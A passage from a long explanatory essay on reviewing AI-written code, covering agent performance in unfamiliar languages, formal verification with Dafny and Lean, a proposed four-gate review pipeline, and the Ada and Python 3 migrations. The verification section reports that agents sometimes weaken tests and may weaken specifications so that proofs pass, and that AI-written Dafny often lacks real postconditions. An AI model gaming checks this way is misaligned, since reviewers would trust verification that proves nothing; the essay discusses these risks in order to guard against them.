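The most common objection to all these languages is that AI models learn from existing code, and hardly any exists in a new language. Ronacher agrees that agents do much better in languages they were trained on, but says other things matter too. In his experience, agents write passable Zig, a fairly rare language, if he points them to the right documentation, but struggle with Apple's Swift, which is common, because the tools for building an app are awkward. A small supply of packages also matters less than it used to. When he needed an Ethernet driver in JavaScript and found versions only in Rust, C and Go, he had an agent write one. He advises language designers to keep to familiar syntax and avoid changing everything at once.

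Zero has changed less cautiously. Between May and August 2026, it changed its syntax, then its main source format, and then its compiler stopped accepting text as direct input. Zig is also rare and fast-changing, a combination Ronacher calls "not optimal" but still passable.

Experiments support much of his reply. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, tested three models on Cangjie, a language that Huawei released in 2024. They gave each model 155 short programming problems, first with no help and then with the documentation, a compiler and up to 15 turns:

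| Model | Solved without help | Solved with documentation and compiler |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 82% |

Much of the gain came from running the code. When Qwen could read the documentation but not run its code, it solved only 54%. Without help, all three models did better when they had to repair an existing Cangjie program, probably because the program showed them the syntax. A company may therefore find a new language easier in its second year, when it has existing code to show the models.

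Stronger models can work in far stranger languages. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on problems in four deliberately difficult languages. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, and the weakest agent solved 11%. A lack of training data seems to be a much smaller obstacle for the best agents than for the rest.

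In Brainfuck, a language with only eight symbols, the best agents usually wrote a Python program to generate the code, a method that would be terrible for a reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64 of 80 problems this way and only 27 when it had to write Brainfuck directly. On one problem, the program it wrote directly was 1,884 bytes long and failed, while the generated one was 24,500 bytes long and passed. An agent has little reason to do this in a language that resembles TypeScript. Still, the result shows that high scores in an unfamiliar language don't guarantee readable code.

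The objection also applies to human reviewers, who have seen very little Bosque themselves and can't use a compiler to find out which of the language's conventions they have misunderstood.

### How to test these languages on reviewers

No published study appears to have timed people reviewing the same program in one of these languages and in an ordinary one. Marron's papers contain no user study. A benchmark for Aver compares its legibility with that of several versions of Python over 108 code changes, but the reviewers were AI models. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026), which proposes a language that mixes code with explanatory essays, leaves experiments to future work.

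A useful experiment would need three versions of each change: one in ordinary TypeScript with strict settings, one in Bosque, and one in TypeScript with the same rules as the Bosque version, expressed through unit types, runtime checks and written preconditions. If reviewers did as well with the third version as with Bosque, the benefit would come from the declarations, and a company could add them without moving its code to a new language.

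The researchers should plant several kinds of fault. In the payment script, these might be a missing approval step, a rule that lets one approval cover two payments, and an instruction to pay the whole bill instead of half. They should run each version's checker first and keep a separate count of the faults it catches, since agents would normally fix those before review. Then they should record how long reviewers take, which of the remaining faults reviewers miss, and how often reviewers object to correct code.

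Engineers would first need a few days of practice in Bosque. Each should review changes in all three versions, but never the same change twice. If times for similar reviews typically vary by a factor of about 1.65 in either direction, a standard calculation shows that detecting a 20% saving in time would take roughly 80 reviews per version. Twenty engineers could provide that by reviewing 12 changes each.

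## Reviewing specifications and proofs in place of code

Bosque puts a program's rules where a reviewer can find them, but its checker proves only some of them, so someone may still have to read the code. With full formal verification, a reviewer could read the specification instead of the code and rely on a proof that the code meets it. AI has become good at writing such proofs, and the programs that check them are very reliable. The specification is the weak point, because people and AI models both get it wrong surprisingly often.

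### How a machine checks a program

Dafny, a language that began at Microsoft Research and that Amazon now supports, puts a method's specification above its code. As in Bosque, `requires` marks a precondition. A method that returns the shortest wait in a list would need `requires |waits| > 0`, because an empty list has no shortest wait. Dafny rejects any call to the method unless it can prove that the list isn't empty. A postcondition, marked `ensures`, must be true when the method finishes.

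For a loop, the author usually also has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after each one. For example, one way to sort a list is to swap the smallest item into first place, then the smallest remaining item into second place, and so on. The invariant is that after *i* passes, the first *i* items are in order and no later item is smaller than any of them. Dafny checks that this is true when *i* is zero and that every pass keeps it true. The whole list must therefore be in order when *i* reaches its length.

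Like Bosque's checker, Dafny uses an SMT solver (Z3) for the logical reasoning, but Dafny's proofs cover lists of any length.

Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs, relies on a much smaller piece of software. A Lean proof is data, and a program called the kernel checks every step of it. The kernel is a few thousand lines long, according to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), written by Lean's creator. The AI that wrote the proof doesn't have to be reliable, because the kernel will reject a faulty step. Other programmers have written independent kernels in other languages, so a team can check the same proof several times. Two of these checkers come with proofs of their own correctness, de Moura says in an October interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026).

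De Moura also helped write Z3, but he thinks solvers are a poor foundation for AI-written software. Their proofs often break when the solver changes, or when a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning. A harmless edit could then make a team's CI pipeline fail.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

This Dafny method should sort a list of waiting times:

```dafny
method Sort(waits: seq<int>) returns (result: seq<int>)
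  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] <= result[j]
{
  result := [];
}
```

The postcondition requires every item in the result to be no larger than the items after it. The method ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no items out of order, so Dafny accepts the program.

The specification also has to say that sorting keeps the items. Requiring the result to have the same length isn't enough, because a list of zeros would pass. Adding that the same values must appear still lets `[30, 60, 30]` become `[30, 60, 60]`. The missing condition has to count how often each value occurs, which is what a multiset does:

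```dafny
  ensures multiset(result) == multiset(waits)
```

Dafny now rejects the empty list, and any method it accepts really does sort.

Experts also leave out this condition. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, a guide to constraining AI-written code, includes a sample test that runs a sorting function on thousands of random lists and checks only that the results are in order. A function that always returned an empty list would pass this test but fail the two ordinary tests printed above it.

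An AI-written specification can even omit what the program is supposed to do. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt another team's system, in which a model writes Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The system's prompt had shown the model example tests, which Dafny assumes are true instead of proving them. Dafny still checked things such as whether the programs would finish, but its acceptance gave a reader almost no information about what most of them did.

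The test behind the 1.9% figure is a little too strict, because a useful postcondition can fail it by spelling out a condition in full instead of referring to a definition. A specification can also pass the test and be useless. In one of the researchers' examples, a definition called `MaxCorrect` should describe the largest number in a list but accepts any number that isn't negative. A method that returns 0 for `[5, 3, 7]` would satisfy it, and a reviewer who trusted the name would miss the mistake.

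### Four gates before a person looks

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, November 2026) proposes organising a whole company around specifications. Agents would write the code and the proofs, and people would review only the specifications of each module's public interface. Engineers would treat the code as they now treat compiler output, which hardly anyone reads. Every change would go through four automatic gates before a person opened it. Hickey works at Google Research but published the proposal independently.

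The first gate shows the reviewer only changes to public specifications and to the types that teams share. It hides the code, the loop invariants and the supporting proofs.

The second check looks for steps that are assumed without proof. In Lean, the keyword `sorry` makes the system accept such a step, and other verification languages have equivalents. A linter rejects any proof that contains one of these, and a further check establishes that the specification itself is well formed.

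The third gate checks whether the specification constrains the code. An agent could write the precondition `requires |waits| < 0`, which no list satisfies, and Dafny would then accept any code, because the code could never be called. The gate therefore requires a proof that at least one real input satisfies both the precondition and the postcondition. It also plants bugs in the code and confirms that the proof fails for each one.

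For the last gate, a separate AI reads the original plain-language request and writes concrete examples of inputs and outputs. The specification must imply every example. The gate also reports speed, memory use and program size.

The faulty sorting specification would pass the first two gates. It would also pass the check for an impossible precondition, since the method does return an ordered result. The planted bugs should expose the fault, because a version that returns `[0]` still gives ordered output and can still be proved correct against the specification. The concrete examples should expose it too, because the specification doesn't imply that `[60, 30]` becomes `[30, 60]`.

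These gates are much less likely to catch a misunderstanding of the request. If the request says "wait 30 seconds and try again" but the product manager wanted at most three attempts, the AI that writes the examples knows no more about that limit than the AI that wrote the specification. Agents may also weaken a specification to make a difficult proof succeed, much as they sometimes weaken tests. Hickey rates this risk as high and would stop agents from editing the specification while they write the code.

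Only part of the design exists. Hickey uses checks like these every day in his own Lean project, and he has published a benchmark of the resources verification requires. The new low-level language in which agents would write code, its compiler and its proof checker are still proposals.

### A measured cost and an estimated saving

The benchmark covers five small components written in Rust. For each one, Hickey (2026), in *SaltBench*, compared an agent that simply wrote the code with an agent that also had to write a specification and prove the code correct in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Both used Claude Opus 5, with three runs per component. The table shows how many times as much the verified version cost, with a range where the answer depends on which runs he counted:

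| Component | Purpose | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Crc32 | Checksums | 1.16 |
| LRU | Discarding the least recently used data | 1.15 to 1.28 |
| LZW | Compression | 1.37 |
| Paxos | Agreement between computers | 2.24 to 2.43 |
| FreeList | Keeping track of free memory | 2.81 to 2.89 |

Hickey treats only the direction of the cost difference as a finding. Verification cost more on all five components, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. He rules out quoting any ratio or range as the general price of verification because identical runs varied so much. Three runs of the same plain FreeList task could cost anything from $13 to $23. He also says the extra cost rises with component size, but FreeList had the highest ratio and the second-smallest set of task files. The ceiling of about 2.9 applies to only one model. For Claude Sonnet 5, he reports three ratios between 4.7 and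 8.3.

Even so, cost is probably not the main obstacle. If a component costs $18 to write, multiplying that by 2.89 adds $34, about an hour of a developer's time at the $35 hourly rate in the Pegatron study. Verification would pay for itself if it saved reviewers more than about an hour.

Hickey estimates that his architecture would cut the attention people spend on review by more than 90%, but nobody has measured this. For the hypothetical team whose agents raised review from 20 hours a week to 60, a 90% cut would leave six hours, compared with 45 after Rust's 25% saving.

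Hickey illustrates the saving with made-up figures for a program that routes messages: 350 lines of code, 1,200 lines of proof and a 15-line specification. Ordinary code review involves no proof, so the fair comparison is between the specification and the code, and the specification has 96% fewer lines. But to save 90% of her time, a reviewer could spend at most 2.3 times as long on each line of specification as on a line of code. If each line of specification took ten times as long, she would save 57%. Hickey plans to start by comparing line counts, which he accepts are only a stand-in for attention.

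The benchmark also doesn't show that the extra money bought better code. Hickey ran hidden tests on the finished programs, and 35 of 36 passed, so the tests could not show whether either group's code was better. The one failure came from an agent that had been told to verify its work, but one failure is too few to judge the method by. Three runs with verification also hit the spending limit before they finished, and none without it did.

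### How often AI succeeds

Reported success rates for AI-written verified code range from less than 1% to 96%, largely because the benchmarks test different tasks. The easiest task is to complete a proof for existing code and an existing specification. DafnyBench tests this with 782 programs whose proof hints are missing. The best model's score has risen from about 68% to about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), and about 96% of the programs could be completed by at least one of the models tested.

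Writing both the code and the proof from a formal specification is harder. The largest benchmark for this task has more than 12,000 problems. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that the success rate on the benchmark's Lean problems was only 27% when the benchmark was released.

Reviewers would benefit most from a system that turns an ordinary-language request into a specification, code and a proof. CLEVER, a set of 161 short Lean problems, tests all three. In the original 2025 evaluation, the best systems solved one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that newer agents solved up to 59 under the same criterion. When a problem's starting materials were sound, the best agent succeeded 96.2% of the time.

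VeriContest's problems, which come from programming contests and require verified Rust, are much harder. Vempaty and colleagues solved 7.8% of its LeetCode problems with their system of seven cooperating agents. The best previously published result was 5.5%, from GPT-5.5, but the two systems had different budgets and numbers of attempts, so the gap may not mean much.

Smaller models that a company can run on its own hardware are catching up on easier problems. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 11 contest problems to be solved in Dafny. Five of the seven solved none when given only the problem description. The models were then given the method's first line, with its inputs and outputs, and could correct their work up to ten times using Dafny's error messages. Gemma 4-31B solved 10 of the 11 and GPT-OSS 120B solved nine.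 Eleven problems are not enough to rank the models, but luck can't explain an improvement this large.

Hardly anyone did this by hand because it took so long. In the same study, the researchers spent about 350 hours writing and agreeing on 60 verified programs, or nearly six hours for each short contest problem.

### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematicians accepted a far larger piece of AI-written work without reading most of it. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had written it with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. A reviewer reading 400 lines an hour would need about 21 working years to finish it. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified the proof within a day, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*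 (2026).

They checked four things. The first was the statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib and which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described its addition more than a year earlier. The second was that the code compiled, which dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.

They then made sure that the code proved the right statement. Someone wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. This rules out a slightly different definition of a familiar term, which could easily go unnoticed in 17 million lines.

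Finally, several kernels checked the proof itself, using an exported copy with no runnable code so that nothing malicious in the original could interfere. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof added no hidden assumptions.

This is close to the review process Hickey wants for software. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, by pengowray, shows that two of the proof's 175,187 files contain everything Alpöge claims to have proved. The other files matter only because the kernels accept them.

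Most software teams don't have such a convenient statement to check against. The hypothesis is that every zero of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of one half. Mathematicians agreed on its meaning long before anyone could prove it, the people who wrote the Lean version had no stake in Alpöge's proof, and the statement will never change. An app's specification is usually new, the same agent may write both it and the code, and a product manager may revise the specification next week.

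A proof also only has to be correct. Nobody will have to extend or repair it, so it can be clumsy or repetitive. The Lean community still hopes mathematicians will explain the new ideas in it, and a company would have a more pressing need to understand its own software.

### When the specification is wrong

The main objection to reviewing specifications is that they can be wrong, incomplete or as long as the code, and there is good evidence for all three. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications in CLEVER, a published benchmark. People had written these specifications carefully, and the functions were short. The benchmark's creators reviewed the findings and accepted every one. If experts make mistakes in half of their specifications for textbook problems, a busy engineer approving a payment rule will probably miss some mistakes too.

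A specification can pass the structural checks and still not match the request. All the programs from Vempaty and colleagues' own system had been verified by Dafny and had a postcondition tied to a separate specification. Between 11% and 15% still failed hidden tests, depending on the benchmark. Most likely, the specification didn't match the request, although a faulty test or translation could also cause a failure.

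Hickey's benchmark includes formal specifications for four of the components. The specification for Crc32 is 1,166 bytes long, and the one for FreeList is 13,849. At 40 characters a line, the FreeList specification would be about 350 lines, the same length as the code in his routing example.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, agrees that validating specifications is the central problem, since only the user knows what she meant. His answer is to test the specification before anyone writes the code. Take an input and its correct output, then change the output in several ways and count how many of the wrong versions the specification rejects:

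*completeness = wrong outputs rejected ÷ wrong outputs tried*

Suppose the input is `[3, 1, 2]` and the wrong outputs are `[]`, `[1, 2]`, `[1, 2, 4]` and `[3, 1, 2]`. The specification that requires only sorted order rejects just the last one, so it scores 25%. If the multiset condition is added, it rejects all four.

This method found a mistake that experts had missed in an AI-written specification for finding the common elements of two lists. The experts had rated the specification "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists but didn't require the result to include every common element, so an empty list satisfied it. However, the score depends on which wrong outputs somebody tries, and Lahiri says these should resemble the mistakes that people and AI actually make.

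He also argues that a partial specification can be useful. TiCoder, which he helped design, generates several versions of a program, finds an input on which they disagree and asks the user which output is right. If she wants a function that returns the elements two lists share, TiCoder may ask whether `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]` should give `[2, 2]`. If she says no, she has specified that the result shouldn't contain duplicates, without reading any code or logic. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written code without TiCoder and 84% with it. A similar question about the upload function, such as whether the app should try again after the tenth failure, would reveal that nobody had set a limit.

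The study was small and used self-contained benchmark problems. Lahiri lists changes to existing software as an open problem, because the specification for a change has to capture both the new behaviour and everything that should stay the same. This is a serious gap for code review, since most pull requests change existing code.

De Moura's reply deals mainly with length and difficulty. He suggests using a slow, simple program as the specification. For example, a program that tries every possible ordering of a list until it finds one that is in order would be too slow to use, but it is easy to see that it sorts. An AI can then write a fast version and prove that the two always give the same result. The reviewer reads ordinary code instead of logic, and a program that always returns an empty list no longer meets the specification.

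Reviewing a specification in place of code works well when the hard part is making a program fast, as in compression or cryptography. It helps much less with a billing system, which consists mostly of rules about discounts, refunds and taxes. Even the simplest correct specification would contain the same rules and be nearly as long as the finished program.

De Moura concedes more about wrong specifications. He asks "who decides what 'correct' means?" and says that a formal specification for a medical device or a voting system contains value judgements that no proof can settle. He argues that people can at least inspect and dispute a public specification more easily than rules buried in code. He suggests that AI could explain the specification in plain language to those who can't read it. But those readers would then be approving the explanation, and somebody would have to check that it matched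 the specification.

### What proofs leave out

In an experiment at the organisation that develops Lean, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The first version of the theorem applied only to data smaller than one gigabyte. A later version, in slides from Lean (2026), lets the caller choose the limit. The theorem would hold even for a library that compressed nothing and returned every file unchanged, but the Lean version also passed zlib's existing tests.

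kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* then describes how a Claude agent attacked the library by feeding it malformed files. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the Lean code. It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ software that every Lean program needs in order to run and that the proofs assume is correct. The agent also used a 156-byte file that gave the size of its contents as several exabytes to crash the part of the library that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about.

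A proof also doesn't guarantee that code is fast enough unless the specification limits its running time. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. When its creators translated these into Python and ran the contest's tests, only six passed, 44 ran out of time, and two ran out of memory. The tests found no wrong answers, and some of the slowness may come from the translation. Hickey's design would let specifications include such limits. For example, his message router may take at most 32 steps plus two for each byte of the message.

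Hardware is harder, because a proof applies to a model of the machine, and real processors and devices sometimes behave differently. Hickey would confine direct contact with the operating system and hardware to a small layer of code that people read in full, and would add checks that run while the program is in use. Large, tangled C++ systems would stay in their existing languages, so reviewers would still read their code.

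A proof also can't show whether people will like the result, so someone has to try the app to find out. Even if the upload app provably waits 30 seconds, users who see the progress bar stuck for that long may think the app has crashed and close it.

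## Ada and Python 3: two earlier attempts to move programmers

Most proposals for making code easier to review, from Rust to machine-checked specifications, ask programmers to give up a language they already know. The US Defense Department ordered its projects to use Ada, a strict language it had commissioned, but dropped the order in 1997. Python's developers released Python 3, an incompatible new version, in 2008 and needed more than eleven years to retire Python 2. Both new languages fixed faults in what people were using, but existing code and libraries discouraged people from switching.

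### Why the Pentagon wanted one language

In the 1970s the department's software used at least 450 languages and dialects, by a widely cited estimate. Many were used by only one project or contractor, so often only the company that had built a system could maintain it, and few languages had enough users to justify good tools. The cost of the department's computer systems rose 51% between 1968 and 1973 even though hardware was getting much cheaper, according to *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a National Research Council committee's review of the policy.

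The department looked for an existing language that met its needs, found none, and held a design competition. A team led by Jean Ichbiah won it in 1979 with the language that became Ada. Ada lets an author declare seconds and milliseconds as separate types:

```ada
type Seconds is range 0 .. 3_600;
type Milliseconds is range 0 .. 3_600_000;

Wait  : Seconds := 30;
Timer : Milliseconds := Wait;
```

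The compiler rejects the last line. An author in a hurry can write `Milliseconds (Wait)`, which compiles and gives 30 milliseconds, but a reviewer can at least see the conversion. Like Rust, Ada also checks list positions while a program runs.

### An order that projects ignored

In 1983 the department ordered the use of Ada for new mission-critical software, such as weapon and command systems. The Department of Defense's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1987) extended the order to nearly everything else, unless another approved language would cost less over a system's life. Congress still thought the change was too slow. It passed a law requiring Ada "where cost effective" from June 1991, as GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991) recounts. (GAO is Congress's audit office.)

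The 1987 policy mostly left old code alone. A system already written in another approved language could keep using that language until somebody redesigned or added more than a third of the software. Commercial products that the department didn't modify were exempt. This resembles Android's policy of writing new code in Rust and leaving the old C++ in place.

For other exceptions, a project had to apply for a waiver with a life-cycle cost analysis and a risk analysis. Very senior officials reviewed the applications and usually approved them. Yet the National Research Council learned of only 31 waivers granted between 1992 and its review in 1996. In 1994, 33% of the mission-critical code written in conventional high-level languages was Ada. Another 22% was C, which had never been on the approved list. Some of that C was older than the policy or exempt from it, but 31 waivers are too few to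 account for the rest.

The committee concluded that many projects had ignored the rule. Managers feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them, so some used Ada where it was a poor choice and others used a different language without asking. No Pentagon official had cracked down on them, according to Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996).

The committee found that the approving offices didn't have the expertise to judge all the requests that full compliance would have brought them. A company that makes senior engineers approve all AI-written code runs the same risk, because the rule works only if the approvers have enough time and knowledge to apply it.

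### What Ada did for quality and cost

The evidence that Ada reduced defects is fairly good. The National Research Council collected these rates of defects per 1,000 lines of code:

| Kind of software | Ada | C | C++ | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilers and programming tools | 0.10 | 0.68 | | |
| Embedded weapon systems | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | |
| Military information systems | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | |
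| NASA flight engineering | 2.1 | | | 4.8 |

The compiler figures come from the most careful comparison, Stephen Zeigler's study of a project with more than a million lines in each language. Features took about 16% more lines in Ada than in C. After correcting for that, he found that a feature in C had 5.9 times as many defects and cost 1.37 times as much as one in Ada. But the programmers were unusually experienced, so other teams might not see the same gap.

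Other results were less favourable to Ada. In one set of telecommunications data, C++ had slightly fewer defects than Ada for the same functionality. Boeing used Ada for 60% of the systems on its 777 airliner and found no correlation between a system's language and how many problems it had. At NASA, Ada projects at first looked cheaper because they reused more code, but Fortran projects made similar gains once they reused code the same way. A later NASA study nevertheless found that Ada's development costs were 40% lower.

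The committee accepted the claim about defects but judged the evidence on cost too weak to be conclusive. Two of its members came from companies that sold Ada products, so its enthusiasm for Ada should be treated with some caution, though it also recommended dropping the Ada requirement for much of the department's software. Zeigler and NASA both found that other factors mattered more than the language. For NASA, these included code reading, in which people examine the code to find faults. None of these comparisons measured whether Ada made code reading quicker.

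The department could have collected much better evidence. GAO's *Status, Costs, and Issues Associated With Defense's Implementation of Ada* (1989) identified about $201 million spent on three organisations promoting Ada or better software methods, and about $190 million spent on studies, demonstrations and tools. The two figures partly overlap. It found no project designed to measure long-term savings. Eight years later, the committee still had no comparable records of the department's experience with C and C++. A company that wants to know whether a stricter language reduces review effort has to start recording that effort before it switches.

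### Why the requirement ended

The early Ada compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive, and good ones arrived several years after the language did. Compilers had improved by the 1990s, but the market had already moved to other languages. Companies that sold databases or graphics software usually supplied an interface for C programs. An Ada interface often came months or years later and cost more.

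Engineers also had career reasons to prefer other languages. In a sample of newspaper job advertisements from 1996, Ada accounted for less than 3% of the references to programming languages and tools, while C and C++ each accounted for more than 23%. Only six of the 53 leading American computer science programmes taught Ada. The department had once been a dominant buyer of software, but commercial demand had grown so much that the department's preferences no longer determined what vendors built or students learned.

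The National Research Council recommended keeping the Ada requirement for warfighting software, where Ada was strong and few commercial alternatives existed, and dropping it elsewhere. It also told the department to spend about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and training or abandon the requirement altogether. At the time, the department was planning to cut that support almost to zero.

In *Use of the Ada Programming Language* (1997), Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary in charge, went further than the committee's main recommendation and ended the requirement to use Ada even for weapons. He told projects to choose a language on engineering grounds. Ada's supporters at Ada Home (1997) asked what other language had been designed for the reliability, safety and security that projects were now supposed to weigh. But one Ada vendor thought the change might help the language. Its marketing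 chief told the trade journalist Keller that many software engineers were hostile to Ada because they had to use it.

### What Python 3 broke

Python's developers couldn't order programmers to move to Python 3, but they controlled the language. They used the new version to remove mistakes they couldn't fix without breaking existing programs.

Some changes were easy to find. In Python 2, `print "Retrying"` displays a word, but in Python 3 the same line is a syntax error because `print` needs brackets. Python's developers supplied a tool called 2to3 that could automatically make that correction throughout a program.

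Other changes altered what a program did without causing any error. This line pauses a program before it retries an upload:

```python
time.sleep(1 / 2)
```

Suppose a program is written to pause for 1 / 2 seconds. Python 2 discards the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so 1 / 2 is zero and the program doesn't pause. In Python 3, it pauses for half a second. The 2to3 tool, which converts Python 2 code to Python 3, didn't change division because the right correction depends on whether the values are whole numbers, and the text of a Python program often doesn't show that.

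The hardest change concerned text. Python 2 let programs mix text with raw bytes, the form in which files and networks carry it, and converted between them automatically. This worked until somebody entered a name such as "Zoë", when the program could crash. Python 3 keeps the two apart and reports an error whenever a program tries to join them. This kind of stricter rule helps reviewers because each conversion now appears in the code. But to adopt it, programmers had to work out whether each string in an old program was really text or bytes.

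### Why libraries had to move first

A Python program runs in a single interpreter, either version 2 or version 3, and every library it imports has to work in that version. Unlike a TypeScript team converting one file at a time, a Python team couldn't run half its program in each version.

Suppose an application uses 40 libraries, and 95% of all libraries work with Python 3. If the gaps fall at random, the chance that all 40 are ready is

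*0.95^40 ≈ 0.13*

so only about one such application in eight could move. At 99%, a third of them would still have to wait. Popular libraries moved sooner than obscure ones, which makes the calculation too gloomy for typical programs, but one obscure library was enough to stop a team.

Library authors had little reason to hurry, because most of their users were still on Python 2. They also couldn't abandon those users, so a library had to support both versions for years. The original plan was to maintain the Python 2 code and generate a Python 3 copy with 2to3 for each release. Many authors found it easier to write one program that ran in both, using the subset of the language the two versions shared and a small package called six (two times three) to hide the remaining differences.

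Python's developers then expanded the subset of the language that worked in both Python 2 and Python 3. Python 3.3 again accepted the `u` prefix on Unicode strings, which was common in Python 2 code but which Python 3 had first rejected as unnecessary. Python 3.5 restored `%` formatting for bytes, which network programs relied on. Neither change improved Python 3 much for new programmers, but each removed a reason to edit thousands of lines of existing code.

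### How Python 2 ended

Python 2.7, the last major version of Python 2, came out in July 2010. Support was originally due to end in July 2015, according to a contributor to *Python 2.7 EOL date* (Python-Dev, 2018), a discussion among the language's developers. In April 2014 the developers moved the date to 2020. Peterson explains in the official release schedule, *PEP 373* (2008, later updated), that the extension was meant to reassure users who could not yet migrate. The schedule also ruled out a Python 2.8, so anyone who wanted new features had to move to Python 3.

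The extension gave large users time, but it also let everyone else put off the work. The developers issued eight more maintenance releases after the original end date. Support stopped on January 1, 2020, and the final release followed that April.

By then the libraries, once an obstacle to switching to Python 3, had become a reason to switch. Django, a popular framework for building websites, dropped support for Python 2 in December 2017, and the numerical library NumPy did so in 2019. Many scientific projects signed a public pledge to drop it by 2020. A team that stayed on Python 2 would get no new versions of the tools it depended on.

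A change to pip, Python's package manager, made dropping support for Python 2 much less disruptive. From version 9, released in 2016, pip read a label stating which versions of Python a package supports. When an author dropped Python 2, users who still had it automatically received the last release of the package that worked for them. Before that, a new release could break their installations, which gave authors a good reason to keep supporting Python 2.

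These measures overlapped, so we can't tell from the dates which moved the most people. The fixed end date probably mattered more once the libraries were ready, because until then even a team that agreed it should move might not have been able to.

### What programmers weigh when they choose a language

Meyerovich and Rabkin (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Programming Language Adoption*, studied how programmers choose languages. They used records of more than 200,000 projects on SourceForge, an early code-sharing site, checked some results against another 590,000 projects, and analysed several surveys. The most useful was a 2012 survey in which 1,679 people rated how strongly each of 14 factors had influenced the choice of language for their latest project.

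More than 60% of respondents said open-source libraries had a medium or strong influence, the highest share for any factor. The next four factors all concerned existing code or the experience of the programmer or team. Safety and correctness ranked tenth, and simplicity ranked last at about 25%. Large companies gave more weight to correctness than small ones did, but also to existing code and knowledge.

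This fits both histories. The order to use Ada did not by itself supply the missing interfaces or experienced programmers. Programmers moving to Python 3 kept nearly all their knowledge of the language but at first lost many of their libraries, which was enough to delay the move for years.

The SourceForge records show that habit and popularity strongly affect which language developers choose. When developers started another project, they kept the same language 18% of the time, averaged across languages, and switched to one of the six most popular 52% of the time. They rarely moved to a language because it resembled their previous one. A new language that looks like TypeScript, as Bosque does, may therefore attract few TypeScript programmers, even if the resemblance makes it easier to learn.

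Meyerovich and Rabkin argue in *Socio-PLT* that many language features have benefits that programmers can't see directly or immediately, and so may not find compelling. Easier review is an example, since the person writing the code does the extra work and a colleague saves the time. Their 2013 paper offers some encouragement to people who want more types. Among 96 professional programmers taking an online course, 45% said types made code more readable, although only 36% said they saw the value of static types. The course used Ruby, which doesn't have static types, so this group was probably more sceptical than most.

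The surveys relied on volunteers and on what people remembered about their decisions. They also covered human programmers. When an agent writes the code, the programmer's experience matters less, though the amount of code in the model's training data has a similar effect. Libraries and existing code matter as much as before.

### Compulsion, a clean break and gradual change

The Pentagon could require its own projects to use Ada, but it couldn't make the companies that built their tools support the language. Project managers also had to pay for Ada training and wait for interfaces, while much of the benefit went to whoever later maintained the system or reused its code. A manager with a deadline and little chance of being punished had good reason to ignore the rule.

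A required language should be easier to enforce on coding agents than on programmers. An agent has no career to protect, and a CI pipeline can reject every new file in the wrong language, which is far more effective than a waiver office. But the reviewers are still people, and they may resent a language they didn't choose. A company also can't order outside developers to supply libraries for that language.

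The clean break made Python 3 more consistent because its designers didn't have to keep every old mistake. But a team got no benefit from switching until its whole program worked in the new version. The break also made more work for library authors, who had to write for both versions, and for Python's own developers, who had to maintain both.

With gradual change, the benefits begin with the first converted file. TypeScript and Android's Rust both spread this way, without waiting for every library to move. The lasting disadvantage is that unconverted code keeps its old faults, and reviewers have to know which kind of code they are reading. But a team can start without depending on anyone else, whereas Ada projects that lacked interfaces and Python teams waiting for a library could not.

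### Five parts of the cost, and what AI changes

AI can most obviously make a migration cheaper by rewriting the code. In 1996 the US Department of Defense had about 50 million lines of Ada in its weapon systems. At the National Research Council's deliberately low figure of $40 to change one line, a complete rewrite would cost $2 billion. An AI agent could write the new lines for a small fraction of that. But at 400 lines an hour, people would need 125,000 hours to review them, or about 62 years of full-time work for one person. Unless a machine can do most of the checking, much of the cost moves from writing to review.

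Replacing libraries should also become easier. Writing an Ada interface to a C library mostly means describing the same functions in Ada, and agents can do this well if the documentation is good. An agent can also write a small missing library from scratch, as Ronacher's did when he needed an Ethernet driver. But the company then has to maintain that code itself, including finding and fixing security flaws that an outside author would otherwise have handled.

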